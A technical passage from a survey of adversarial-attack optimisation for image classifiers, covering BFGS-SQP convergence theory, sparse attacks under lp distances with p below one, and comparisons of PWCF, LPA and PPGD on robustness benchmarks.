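$$\min_d \ \mu \max_{z \in B_0} \big\{ f(x_k) + \nabla f(z)^\top d \big\} + \sum_i \max_{z \in B_i} \max\big\{ c_i(x_k) + \nabla c_i(z)^\top d, \ 0 \big\} + \tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H_k d .$$

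BFGS-SQP, the algorithm in GRANSO and therefore in PWCF, solves a direction problem of the same form as the one in SQP-GS, but uses only the gradients at $x_k$. SQP-GS also samples gradients nearby so that the step accounts for every slope found there, and its convergence proof depends on these samples. The developers of BFGS-SQP acknowledge that it has no such proof. In 2020, Asl and Overton still knew of no theoretical results for it, though they found it typically much more efficient than SQP-GS.

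Curtis and Que (2015), in *A Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Nonconvex, Nonsmooth Optimization with Global Convergence Guarantees*, combine BFGS with adaptive gradient sampling to keep both the speed and the proof. BFGS usually gets close to a stationary point quickly, and the sampling ensures that the run continues to it. They prove convergence with probability one under loose assumptions, but only for unconstrained problems. *Noisy Gradient Sampling* (2026) proves a similar result when the values and gradients contain bounded errors, even biased ones. It adds a tolerance to the line search so that noise can't make the search fail. This method would suit attacks in low-precision arithmetic if it needed fewer samples.

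### Why BFGS usually works on kinks

As in GRANSO, BFGS shortens its steps across a kink, while its steps along the kink can stay long. The convergence theory tracks the matrix $H$, which estimates the inverse of the curvature ($H_k$ in the description of GRANSO was the curvature itself). Each update chooses $H$ so that multiplying it by the latest change in gradient gives the latest step. Near a kink the steps shrink towards zero but the gradient still jumps by a fixed amount, so multiplying by $H$ must reduce that jump almost to zero. On $4|u| + v$ every jump is along $u$, so $H$ becomes small in that direction and the search turns towards $v$. Full BFGS does find the direction in which this function decreases without bound.

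For nonsmooth functions in general, researchers had long had experience and little theory. Asl and Overton noted in 2020 that nobody could prove convergence even for $u^2 + |v|$. Gebken (2025), in *Technical results on the convergence of quasi-Newton methods for nonsmooth optimization*, proved a conditional result for a well-behaved class of piecewise differentiable functions. If the iterates have a limit, and if the only eigenvalues of $H$ that vanish are those that the gradient jumps force to vanish, then the limit is Clarke stationary. (The eigenvalues measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks in its main directions.)

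Gebken tested this eigenvalue behaviour but didn't prove it. The tests used ten random functions of ten variables, each the maximum of six smooth pieces. Six pieces allow five independent jumps, and in all ten runs five eigenvalues fell towards zero while the sixth did not. Gebken used 500-digit arithmetic for some experiments, because $H$ becomes so distorted that ordinary computer precision fails.

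Xie (2026) settled the open case and many others in *BFGS on Convex Nonsmooth Functions*. Full BFGS converges to the minimum of $u^2 + |v|$, of every norm, and of many sums of a smooth convex function and a norm. It also converges from any start close enough to a unique minimum when the function has a smooth formula on each of finitely many polyhedral pieces. The proofs allow any positive definite starting matrix and assume nothing about the eigenvalues, but they do assume that the run continues indefinitely and that the function has a gradient at every iterate. Xie checked all the results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

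### Functions that defeat BFGS

Lewis and Overton had also posed a broader challenge in 2013, part of which was to prove or disprove that BFGS, started at random on a semialgebraic function, reaches Clarke-stationary points with probability one. Lai disproved this in *BFGS can converge to non-Clarke-stationary points with positive probability* (2026). According to Xie's account, Lai built a nonconvex semialgebraic function, growing without limit in every direction, on which BFGS can fall into a repeating cycle around a nonstationary point. The function's curvature pulls nearby runs into the same cycle. BFGS therefore fails from an open region of starting points and matrices, and a random start can land in that region with positive probability.

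Xie then asked whether convexity would prevent such failures, and found that it does not. One counterexample, with rounded coefficients, is

$$F(u, v) = \max\{\, u, \ \ -u - v/8, \ \ 0.318u - 1.025v, \ \ v - 17 \,\} .$$

Its minimum is −1, at $(-1, 16)$. BFGS starts near $(0.888, -0.082)$ with the identity matrix and a standard line search that tries a step length of 1 first, then halves it as needed.

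| | $u$ | $v$ | $F$ | Accepted step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.888 | −0.082 | 0.888 | |
| After step 1 | −0.112 | −0.082 | 0.122 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.012 | −0.067 | 0.072 | 1/4 |
| After step 3 | 0.053 | −0.005 | 0.053 | 1/16 |

After three steps, the position and the matrix are exact copies of the originals, shrunk to about 6% of their size. The first three pieces of $F$ look the same at every scale around the origin, so the pattern repeats every three steps and the run converges to $(0, 0)$. $F$ is 0 there, but moving towards $(-1, 16)$ would immediately lower it.

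The gradients of the three pieces that meet at the origin are $(1, 0)$, $(-1, -0.125)$ and $(0.318, -1.025)$. The jumps between them span the plane, so BFGS shrinks $H in every direction. On $4|u| + v$, the gradient did not jump along $v$, which left BFGS one direction free of jumps.

In Xie's examples, BFGS fails from single starting points or from sequences of separate ones. It is not known whether a convex function can make BFGS fail from a region of positive volume. The cycle is also sensitive to small errors. An error in the starting position stays the same size while the cycle shrinks to 6% of its previous size in every round, so a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ is as large as the cycle after about 13 rounds.

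Smoothness alone would not guarantee that BFGS converges. In *Counterexamples for BFGS-type methods under arbitrary strong Wolfe constants*, Diao (2026) constructed, for every choice of the two line-search constants, an infinitely differentiable function of two variables on which BFGS runs forever with a gradient of length exactly 1. Each function is bounded below and has a Lipschitz gradient.

### What this means for PWCF

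None of the positive theorems covers PWCF. Xie's convergence results apply to unconstrained convex functions, but a neural network's loss is not convex, and GRANSO changes the weight on the objective as it runs. Xie's results do help explain why BFGS works despite the kinks in norms and folded constraints, which are convex when the functions inside them are.

Lai's result rules out a guarantee for BFGS that covers all semialgebraic functions, and the unconstrained part of PWCF's algorithm is BFGS. The margin loss of a ReLU network and LPIPS computed from such a network are both semialgebraic. Any guarantee for attacks would therefore have to use a special property of networks or add something to the algorithm, such as sampled gradients. But Lai's function was constructed to make BFGS fail, and the proof gives no reason to think that attack losses resemble it.

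High dimension may offer some protection against Xie's kind of cycle. In the plane, three slopes meeting at one point are enough to produce jumps in every direction, whereas for a CIFAR-10 image it would normally take 3,073. No theorem guarantees this protection for nonconvex losses.

Xie's example also exposes a weakness in GRANSO's stopping test, which multiplies a combination of recent gradients by the inverse curvature matrix before measuring its length. The shortest combination of the three gradients has length 0.062, clearly not zero, but after one round the matrix has shrunk to 6% of its original size and the product is about 0.004, below PWCF's tolerance of 0.01. Once the recent points are close enough together for the test to include them, it can pass at a point that isn't stationary. A start very near Xie's follows the cycle for a round or two, which may be long enough for this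 to happen. Measuring the combination without the matrix would catch the error.

For large photographs, where the full matrix takes too much memory, the limited-memory version of BFGS raises a more practical doubt. In 2019, Asl and Overton analysed the simplest limited-memory method, which stores one update and uses the usual scaling, on

$$f(x) = a|x_1| + x_2 + \dots + x_n .$$

With the same kind of line search as in Xie's example, it fails from every start with $x_1 \ne 0$ if $a \ge 2\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 111 for $n = 3072$. Their experiments suggest that storing more updates only raises the threshold. In their 2020 tests, limited-memory BFGS often broke down far from the solution where full BFGS did well. The limited-memory method failed less often without scaling, but ran slowly. For large problems they recommend replacing the nonsmooth function with a smooth approximation. An attack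 could, for example, replace $\|z\|_2$ in the distance with $\sqrt{\|z\|_2^2 + \epsilon^2}$ for a small $\epsilon$.

### Whether a stationary point is a good attack

For nonconvex functions, Clarke stationarity is a weak condition. The function $-|z|$ has a maximum at zero, but its Clarke subdifferential there is the interval from −1 to 1, the same as for $|z|$, so zero is stationary for both. Suppose an attacker's loss rises by $|z|$ when a pixel changes by $z$. The unaltered image is then the worst point for the attacker, yet it is stationary. Xie cites an example by Lewis and Zhang in which BFGS converges to a similar point, which is Clarke stationary even though the function falls at a steady rate in some directions from it.

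Random noise doesn't always dislodge an algorithm from such a point. *Nonminimizing Attraction of Stochastic Subgradient Methods on Semialgebraic Functions* (2026) constructs a function of two variables that is smooth everywhere except at the origin. The origin is not a minimum, but it is Clarke stationary because zero is an average of the gradients near it. No sequence of those nearby gradients tends to zero. The steps of a subgradient method circle the origin in a shrinking cycle of four, and small bounded disturbances do not break the cycle. The method is therefore attracted to the only point where the function is not smooth, even though a random start would never hit that point.

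Flat losses are a more familiar problem. When large logits make the cross-entropy almost flat, a stopping test with a tolerance of 0.01 can end the search before the first step, while the model still labels the image correctly. The margin loss has no such flat region, so the choice of loss matters as much here as the smoothness of the distance.

Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that for some adversarially trained models, most of the points where an attack settles are about equally good for the attacker. For other models, these points differ widely in quality, and an attacker can't tell from any property of the distance which kind of model they face.

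## Attacks under ℓp with p below one

The $\ell_p$ distances with $p$ between 0 and 1 satisfy PWCF's stated condition, but they are not locally Lipschitz, a property that most convergence theory for nonsmooth functions requires. Researchers are interested in these distances because they favour attacks that change few pixels.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes these distances as soft versions of the $\ell_0$ count. Under $\ell_0$, changing a pixel value by 0.01 counts as much as changing it by 1. With $p = 0.5$ and no outer root, the small change adds 0.1 to the distance and the full change adds 1. An attacker can therefore alter some pixels completely and use less of the allowed distance on others by altering them only slightly.

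### Why a spread-out change costs more

Suppose an attacker splits a total change of 1 evenly over $k$ pixel values. The $\ell_1$ norm is 1 for every $k$, but for general $p$ the size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \big( k \cdot k^{-p} \big)^{1/p} = k^{1/p - 1} ,$$

which equals $k$ when $p = 0.5$. This is why the midpoint between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ falls outside the ball of radius 1, so that the ball is not convex.

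Dropping the outer root from $(\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$ restores the triangle inequality, because $z^p$ is concave and zero at $z = 0$, which gives $(a + b)^p \le a^p + b^p$ for non-negative $a$ and $b$. The unit ball is still not convex. For $p = 1/2$, the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have size 1 without the root, but their midpoint has size 1.41 and so lies outside the ball.

An $\ell_1$ budget does much less to keep a change concentrated than a budget with $p$ below one. For example, an $\ell_1$ budget of 4 allows either four changes of 1 or 32 changes of 0.125. With $p = 0.5$, the four larger changes have a combined size of 16, and the 32 smaller ones have a combined size of 128. When Shirian and colleagues limited how much any single value could change, $\ell_1$ attacks on ordinary models remained nearly as successful but spread their changes more widely. The median effective number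 of changed values, which the paper defines as $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$, nearly tripled.

### Slopes without limit

Write $S = \sum_j |\delta_j|^p$, so that $\|\delta\|_p = S^{1/p}$. The slope formula for the other $\ell_p$ distances follows from the chain rule, which works for $p$ below one too:

$$\frac{\partial \|\delta\|_p}{\partial \delta_i} = \frac{1}{p} S^{1/p - 1} \cdot p\,|\delta_i|^{p-1} \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i) = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i) \left( \frac{\|\delta\|_p}{|\delta_i|} \right)^{1-p} .$$

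For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = (0.04, 0.0001)$, the sum $S = \sum_i |\delta_i|^p$ is $0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21$. The slopes of $\|\delta\|_p = S^{1/p}$ in the two coordinates are $0.21/0.2 = 1.05$ and $0.21/0.01 = 21$. If the second change shrinks to $10^{-6}$, its slope rises to 201, and at $10^{-8}$ it is 2,001.

When p is below one, the distance has no bounded rate of change near an image with an unchanged pixel value. The set of such images has zero volume, but a sparse attack is designed to produce them. For example, a perturbation that changes ten values of a CIFAR-10 image leaves the other 3,062 unchanged.

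Plain gradient steps work poorly near these images. If an attack reduces the distance with a step size of 0.001, the pixel with slope 21 moves from 0.0001 above its original value to 0.0209 below it, about 200 times as far away. Where a pixel's change is exactly zero, automatic differentiation may return an error value, as it can for LPIPS at the unaltered image.

### How unchanged pixels get stuck

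In the min-radius form, the steep slopes can keep a pixel's change at zero even when changing that pixel would give a better attack. Suppose an attack on two pixels succeeds once $20\delta_1 + 30\delta_2 \ge 0.6$. Changing only the first pixel works if it changes by 0.03, but the best solution is to change only the second, by 0.02.

To get from $(0.03, 0)$ to $(0, 0.02)$, an optimiser has to move the change from the first pixel to the second. With $p = 0.5$, the size rises from 0.03 to 0.05 at $(0.018, 0.008)$ before it falls to 0.02, so the optimiser is stuck at a local minimum. Under $\ell_1$, the size falls steadily along the same path. In an image with thousands of pixels, each choice of pixels to change can produce its own local minimum.

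Penalty attacks have the same difficulty. If changing a pixel by $\delta$ lowers the attack term by $5\delta$ but raises the penalty by $\sqrt{\delta}$, the change lowers the total objective only when $\delta$ exceeds 0.04. A larger weight on the attack term moves this threshold closer to zero but never removes it. With the outer root, the penalty rises with slope 1 as the first pixel moves away from zero, but its slope is then infinite for every other pixel.

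Stationarity tests don't reveal the problem. The slopes of $\sqrt{|z|}$ are unbounded near zero, so the definition of the Clarke subdifferential for locally Lipschitz functions doesn't apply there. The general definition gives the whole real line at zero, and adding a loss with a finite slope leaves that set unchanged. The unaltered image therefore counts as stationary for any such loss when the attack penalises $\sum_i \sqrt{|\delta_i|}$. This is correct, because the image is a local minimum, but it doesn't show whether a good attack exists.

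### The limit at p = 0

As $p$ falls towards zero, the distance without its outer root approaches the $\ell_0$ count, and its steep rise next to zero becomes a jump. For $(0.04, 0.0001)$, the value is 0.21 at $p = 0.5$, 1.12 at $p = 0.1$ and 1.88 at $p = 0.01$, tending to 2.

ℓ0 counts the values an attack changes. If an attack has slightly changed all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this count falls only when a value returns exactly to its original level. The gradient of the count is zero until then, so practical attacks either approximate the count or avoid differentiating it.

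### Smoothing and reweighting

One remedy replaces $|z|^p$ with $(z^2 + \eta)^{p/2}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. For $p = 0.5$ the slope is

$$\frac{z}{2 (z^2 + \eta)^{3/4}} ,$$

which is zero at $z = 0$ and never exceeds about $0.31\,\eta^{-1/4}$. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$, the limit is 3.1. In the penalty example, where the attack term has a slope of 5, the pixel can then move away from zero. With $\eta = 10^{-8}$ the limit is 31, and the pixel stops after a change of about 0.00001. An attack can therefore start with a large $\eta$ and lower it gradually.

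For any fixed $\eta$, the smoothed distance is locally Lipschitz, so the usual theory applies, but it differs slightly from the original distance. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$, each unchanged pixel value contributes 0.1 instead of zero, which adds up to about 307 over a CIFAR-10 image. The user has to subtract this constant before comparing the sum with a budget. Smoothing also tends to leave many tiny changes, which the attack must round to zero at the end.

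Iterative reweighting replaces the concave curve with a series of straight lines.

1. Run an ordinary $\ell_1$ attack.
2. Give each pixel value the weight $w_i = p\,(|\delta_i| + \eta)^{p-1}$, which is the slope of $(|\delta_i| + \eta)^p$ at the current change.
3. Run an attack that minimises the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i |\delta_i|$.
4. Return to step 2 until the weights settle.

With $p = 0.5$ and $\eta = 10^{-4}$, a change of 0.04 gets a weight of 2.5, a change of 0.0001 gets 35 and an unchanged value gets 50. The next round therefore tends to remove small changes and keep large ones. Each line touches the concave curve at the current change and lies above it elsewhere, so any reduction in the weighted sum reduces $\sum_i (|\delta_i| + \eta)^p$ by at least as much. Weighted $\ell_1$ balls are convex, and projecting onto them takes little compute. But the result depends on the $\ell_1$ attack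 in step 1, because pixels that it leaves unchanged start the next round with the highest weight.

### Thresholding for p = 1/2

A proximal method never differentiates the distance. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which gives each pixel a proposed change $w$, and then replaces $w$ with the solution of

$$\min_y \ \frac{1}{2\lambda} (y - w)^2 + |y|^p .$$

The first term keeps $y$ close to the proposal, and the second penalises its size. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, tried $p = 1/2$ and $p = 2/3$ as substitutes for the $\ell_0$ count because this small problem has an exact formula for both. For $p = 1/2$, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, give the solution as

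$$y = \frac{2}{3} w \left( 1 + \cos\Big( \frac{2\pi}{3} - \frac{2\varphi}{3} \Big) \right), \qquad \varphi = \arccos\left( \frac{\lambda}{4} \Big( \frac{|w|}{3} \Big)^{-3/2} \right) ,$$

if $|w|$ exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Their expression for the threshold simplifies to $1.5\,\lambda^{2/3}$. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it is 0.015. A proposal just above 0.015 becomes 0.01, so no pixel ends up with a change between zero and 0.01.

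The table compares this rule with the $\ell_1$ rule, which subtracts $\lambda$ from every change, and the $\ell_0$ rule, which keeps changes above $\sqrt{2\lambda} \approx 0.045$ and sets the rest to zero.

| Proposed change | $p = 1$ | $p = 1/2$ | $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

Thresholding can free a stuck pixel if the gradient step is long enough to carry it past the threshold. Suppose the step size is $\alpha$ and the weight on the distance is 0.01, so that $\lambda = 0.01\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an unchanged pixel moves if the slope of the loss exceeds 0.15. With a step size a thousand times smaller, the slope must exceed 1.5. Very short steps would therefore never free the pixel. To handle this, Sadiku and colleagues first search for the largest weight at which the first step changes any pixel,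 then search for a weight at which the attack succeeds.

Matyasko and Chau adjust the weight during the run, shifting it towards the loss while the model still classifies the image correctly and towards the distance once it doesn't. On three CIFAR-10 models and five limits on the number of changed pixels, their attack reduced average accuracy to 25.0%, compared with 30.5% for CornerSearch, the best competitor, and 35.2% for a version of PGD for $\ell_0$. These results are for the whole attack with 100 restarts, so they don't isolate the effect of $p = 1/2$.

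GSE, the attack by Sadiku and colleagues, has two phases and uses $p = 1/2$ only in the first, to choose which pixels to change. It does this because an attack that uses $p = 1/2$ throughout changes few pixels, but by so much that people notice.

1. Run proximal steps with a separate weight for each pixel, and lower the weight near pixels that have already changed, so that the changes form clusters.
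2. Keep only the pixels whose weight has fallen, and minimise the loss plus an $\ell_2$ penalty over those pixels.

On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ordinarily trained model, GSE always succeeded and changed an average of 41.7 of the 1,024 pixels, in 1.7 clusters. StrAttack, an older attack that also groups its changes, changed an average of 118 pixels in 7.5 clusters. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, GSE changed an average of 1,629 pixels and StrAttack 7,265. With a vision transformer, GSE changed 941 and StrAttack 3,589.

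### Smooth substitutes for the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count itself with a smooth function,

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma} , \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

A pixel change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.04 as 0.62, and a change of 0.0001 as 0.00001. The slope is zero at an unchanged pixel and never exceeds about 21. The attack is also called σ-zero.

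1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus $\hat\ell_0(\delta)/n$. The loss is the amount by which the correct class still leads, plus 1 while the model is right.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, take a step and clip the pixels to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks over the run.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
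4. Raise $\tau$ slightly if the image fools the model, and lower it if not.
5. Keep the successful image with the fewest changes so far.

The first step is large enough to cross the barrier around zero. The value with the steepest slope moves by up to 1, and values with less than 30% of that slope return to zero. The adaptive threshold then removes the tiny changes that a smooth function leaves.

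The table gives the median number of changed values, out of 3,072, that four attacks needed on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations.

| Attack | Trained against $\ell_\infty$ | Trained against $\ell_2$ | Trained against $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 63 | 55 | 75 |
| FMN | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Brendel–Bethge, from a misclassified image | 16 | 17 | 34 |
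| σ-zero | 11 | 15 | 32 |

σ-zero took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds per image on these models, and the Brendel–Bethge attack took 3.9 to 5.3 seconds. PDPGD is Matyasko and Chau's attack, and its poor showing is partly a matter of settings. Cinà and colleagues ran it with default settings, whereas its developers tuned the step size for each model and used many restarts.

Other attacks choose which pixels to change separately from how much to change them. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) does this for groups of pixels, using a mask of zeros and ones to set which groups the attack may change. The budget limits the number of ones, and the attack doesn't need a gradient of that count.

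### What theory covers non-Lipschitz distances

Proximal methods have a convergence guarantee that holds even when the penalty is the $\ell_0$ count. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) applies this guarantee to an attack that penalises the count and limits the size of each change. The penalty may be discontinuous if it takes the lower value at each jump, as the count does. But the loss must have a Lipschitz gradient, which rules out the kinks of ReLU networks. A network with smooth activations and a cross-entropy loss could meet this requirement.

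The guarantee is also weak, because it ensures only a critical point, where first-order information gives no direction that improves the objective. The unaltered image is always a critical point of an objective that penalises the count, for the same reason that it is stationary under $\sum_i \sqrt{|\delta_i|}$.

Gradient sampling allows kinks in the loss, but its standard theorem needs a locally Lipschitz objective. Burke and Lin (2021), in *Convergence of the Gradient Sampling Algorithm on Directionally Lipschitz Functions*, extend it to some functions with unbounded slopes. A function is directionally Lipschitz at $x$ if there is a direction $u$ and a fixed rate $M$ such that

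$$\frac{f(z + tv) - f(z)}{t} \le M$$

for all $z$ near $x$ with $f(z)$ near $f(x)$, all directions $v$ near $u$, and all small steps $t > 0$. The function may fall as steeply as it likes in these directions, but it must not rise faster than $M$.

*Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* uses two functions to show the limits of the extended theory. The theory covers $\sqrt{\max(0, z)}$ at zero, because decreasing $z$ never raises the function. It doesn't cover $\sqrt{|z|}$ there, because that function rises at an unbounded rate in both directions. An $\ell_p$ distance with $p$ below one behaves like $\sqrt{|z|}$ at any unchanged pixel that the attacker could make either lighter or darker, so the extended theory excludes the sparse perturbations that such distances favour.

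Attacks that can only brighten a picture are an exception. The size of the change can then be $\sum_i \max(0, \delta_i)^p$, with a separate penalty for darkening, and this sum is directionally Lipschitz everywhere. Even then, Burke and Lin's theorem is weaker than the original, because the run may converge to a point that isn't stationary if the Clarke subdifferential there is empty or the steepest descent direction lies at the edge of the directions with a finite rate. Burke and Lin don't know whether the subdifferential can be empty in this way, or whether a different search direction would avoid the second case.

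Optimisers work better on other non-Lipschitz functions in practice than the theory suggests. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* reports that, on controller-design problems with such functions, SQP-GS often found better solutions than BFGS-SQP, the algorithm inside PWCF, when given enough time. The advantage was larger on the non-Lipschitz problems than on the Lipschitz ones. However, SQP-GS would need far too many gradients for attacks on images.

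### Who has tested p below one

PWCF's developers tested $p = 1.5$ and $p = 8$ but nothing below 1, although the abstract of *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* includes distances with $p$ below 1. The paper leaves out $\ell_0$ because it isn't a norm, but neither is $\ell_p$ for any $p$ between 0 and 1.

PWCF's random starts would avoid the points without a gradient, but they would far exceed the attack's budget. With $p = 0.5$, an attacker with a budget of 100 can change ten values by 1. A start that changes all 3,072 values by 0.01 has a size of about 94,000 and a slope of 3,072 with respect to each value. The solver would have to undo almost all of these changes in its first iterations. It might succeed, but no published test of PWCF shows that it would.

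Even *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covers only $p \ge 1$. Matyasko and Chau, as well as Sadiku and colleagues, ran attacks with $p$ below one, but they did so to change few pixels. They report the number of changed pixels and standard norms, not robust accuracy at a budget measured with $p = 1/2$.

In 2022, Levine and Feizi proposed a defence against attacks with $p$ below one. They said that such attacks had yet to emerge in practice, although Matyasko and Chau had already used them as a substitute for $\ell_0$. The defence divides each pixel's possible values into bins of random width and shows the classifier only the edges of the bin containing the pixel's value. The widths are chosen so that two values $\delta$ apart fall into different bins with probability $\delta^p / \alpha$, for a chosen $\alpha \ge 1$. If an attack changes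 each value $i$ by $\delta_i$, the score for each class, averaged over the random bins, can then change by at most $\frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_i |\delta_i|^p$.

This gives a proven lower limit on the robustness radius. If the top class leads by 0.4 and $\alpha = 10$, no attack with $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$ below $0.4 \times 10 / 2 = 2$ can change the prediction. With $p = 0.5$, this rules out any attack that changes only one value, even across its full range, or 19 values by 0.01 each. For 8-bit images, the average runs over a finite set of cases, so the program can compute it exactly. A successful attack under the same distance would give an upper limit on the radius, and the gap between the two limits would be the remaining uncertainty about the model's robustness.

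## Which methods find stronger attacks in tests

PWCF succeeded more often than LPA or PPGD in the only test of all three on the same model, but that test was too easy to show how strong attacks rank against each other. Under the standard norms, PWCF and APGD perform almost equally well, but PWCF takes about ten times as long. Most of these results come from Liang and colleagues, who developed PWCF.

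### LPIPS with a budget of 0.5

Liang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist LPIPS attacks. They used all 5,000 images in the ImageNet-100 validation set. An attack counted as a success only if the model misclassified the altered image and the image stayed within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 of the original.

| Attack | Success, margin loss | Over budget, margin loss | Success, cross-entropy | Over budget, cross-entropy |
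|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 100% | 0% | 93.6% | 0.62% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% | 3.54% | 73.8% |
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% | 25.5% | 5.44% |

The choice of loss affected the success rate more than the choice between the two best attacks, PWCF and LPA. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss raised LPA's success rate by 16.5 percentage points, while PWCF beat LPA by only 3 points when both used the margin loss.

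Fast-LPA scored badly mainly because it has no final projection. With the margin loss, 58.4% of its images were within the budget, and nearly all of those fooled the model.

PWCF succeeded on every image, so every image has an adversarial example within the budget of 0.5. Most are probably much closer than that. Liang and colleagues used PWCF to search for the smallest successful distance on 85 of the images, and every distance it found was far below 0.5. If an image's nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.1, an attack that finds one at 0.4 and an attack that finds one at 0.1 both count as successes, so the success rate at 0.5 is a weak measure of how well an attack optimises. A budget of 0.12 would distinguish the two, but Liang and colleagues did not run LPA or PPGD at smaller budgets. They also did not compare PWCF with ALMA, which minimises LPIPS directly. LPA still missed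 about 3% of images on this easy test, which counts against it.

The small radii can also mean that the model is weak, so they don't justify Liang and colleagues' conclusion that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. Whether a budget is reasonable depends on what people notice. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether they were the same. At a budget of 0.5, people called 27% of LPA's pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. Most of LPA's changes therefore went unnoticed, at least at a glance.

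### The same attacks in their developers' hands

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPGD and LPA on ImageNet-100 at three budgets, against models trained to resist LPIPS attacks.

| LPIPS budget | PPGD success | PPGD pairs people called different | LPA success | LPA pairs people called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 47.9% | 7% | 76.5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 9% | 98.4% | 27% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 25% | 100% | 45% |

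LPA was stronger at every budget, but its changes were also easier to see. PPGD with a budget of 1 had a success rate of 91.8%, and LPA with a budget of 0.5, which was about as visible, had a success rate of 98.4%. The gap between the two attacks is much narrower at equal visibility than at equal LPIPS.

LPA's 98.4% is close to the 97.0% that Liang and colleagues measured, which suggests that both groups computed LPIPS in the same way. However, the formula in Liang and colleagues' paper omits the division by layer size. Without that division, the distances would be many times larger, so a budget of 0.5 would be far tighter.

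Laidlaw and colleagues, who developed PPGD, report a success rate of 68.6% for it, but Liang and colleagues report 38.5%. Part of the gap may arise because Laidlaw and colleagues include pictures that the model already mislabels, about a quarter of the total, and Liang and colleagues may have left these out. On correctly labelled pictures alone, Laidlaw and colleagues' figures give about 59% for PPGD, still about 20 points above Liang and colleagues' result, and about 98% for LPA.

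The projection could explain the rest. If Liang and colleagues counted only correctly labelled pictures, their PPGD runs left about 46% accuracy over the whole set. Laidlaw and colleagues' PPGD left a similar 45.2% on a similar model when it used bisection, the weaker projection in their test. This is a guess, because Liang and colleagues do not say which projection or how many steps they used. Either way, PPGD can do better than 38.5%.

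Whether PPGD or LPA is the stronger attack can also depend on the projection method. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both at a budget of 0.25, measuring LPIPS with the attacked network's own features. LPA left 39.6% accuracy with bisection, 3.7 points less than PPGD, but 53.8% with Newton's method, 4.1 points more than PPGD.

LPA usually finds stronger attacks than PPGD without using more computation. By Laidlaw and colleagues' formulas, a 40-step PPGD attack with bisection takes about 800 forward passes when AlexNet measures the distance, compared with about 600 for LPA.

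### Checks under ℓ1.5 and ℓ8

For $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$, Liang and colleagues had no other attack to compare with PWCF, so they checked whether PWCF's results on 60 CIFAR-10 images were consistent with each other.

One check concerns the order of the radii. For any change $\delta$, the norm never rises as $p$ grows:

$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} \ge \|\delta\|_2 \ge \|\delta\|_8 .$$

The true radii $r_p$ must satisfy $r_8 \le r_2 \le r_{1.5}$, and PWCF's estimates were in this order. To prove the second inequality, let $\delta^*$ be the smallest successful change under $\ell_{1.5}$. It also succeeds as an $\ell_2$ attack, so $r_2 \le \|\delta^*\|_2 \le \|\delta^*\|_{1.5} = r_{1.5}$. The same argument gives $r_8 \le r_2$.

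A poor optimiser could easily pass this check. If a change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its $\ell_2$ norm is about 20 times its $\ell_8$ norm. If an attack is close to even, PWCF could overestimate the $\ell_8$ radius tenfold and still get the order right.

The other check uses the max-loss form to test the radii found with the min-radius form. Liang and colleagues set each image's budget first to 0.8 times its estimated radius and then to 1.2 times. If the radii are exact and the max-loss search is perfect, robust accuracy should be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger one.

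| Distance | Robust accuracy at 0.8 × radius | Robust accuracy at 1.2 × radius |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_{1.5}$ | 98.33% | 13% |
| $\ell_8$ | 93.33% | 1% |

The two columns show different errors. At 0.8 times the radius, PWCF broke one image under $\ell_{1.5}$ and four under $\ell_8$, so its estimated radii for those images were at least 25% too large. At 1.2 times the radius, an adversarial example must exist because PWCF had already found one, but under $\ell_{1.5}$ the max-loss search failed to find any on about eight of the 60 images (13%).

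Neither check compares PWCF with another method. If both searches miss the same closer adversarial examples, for instance at half the estimated radius, the results still look consistent. Measuring the $\ell_{1.5}$ size of the perturbations FAB found for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ would have been an easy outside check. If any were smaller than PWCF's radius, that radius would be too large. Projected gradient descent with a numerical projection would be another natural comparison.

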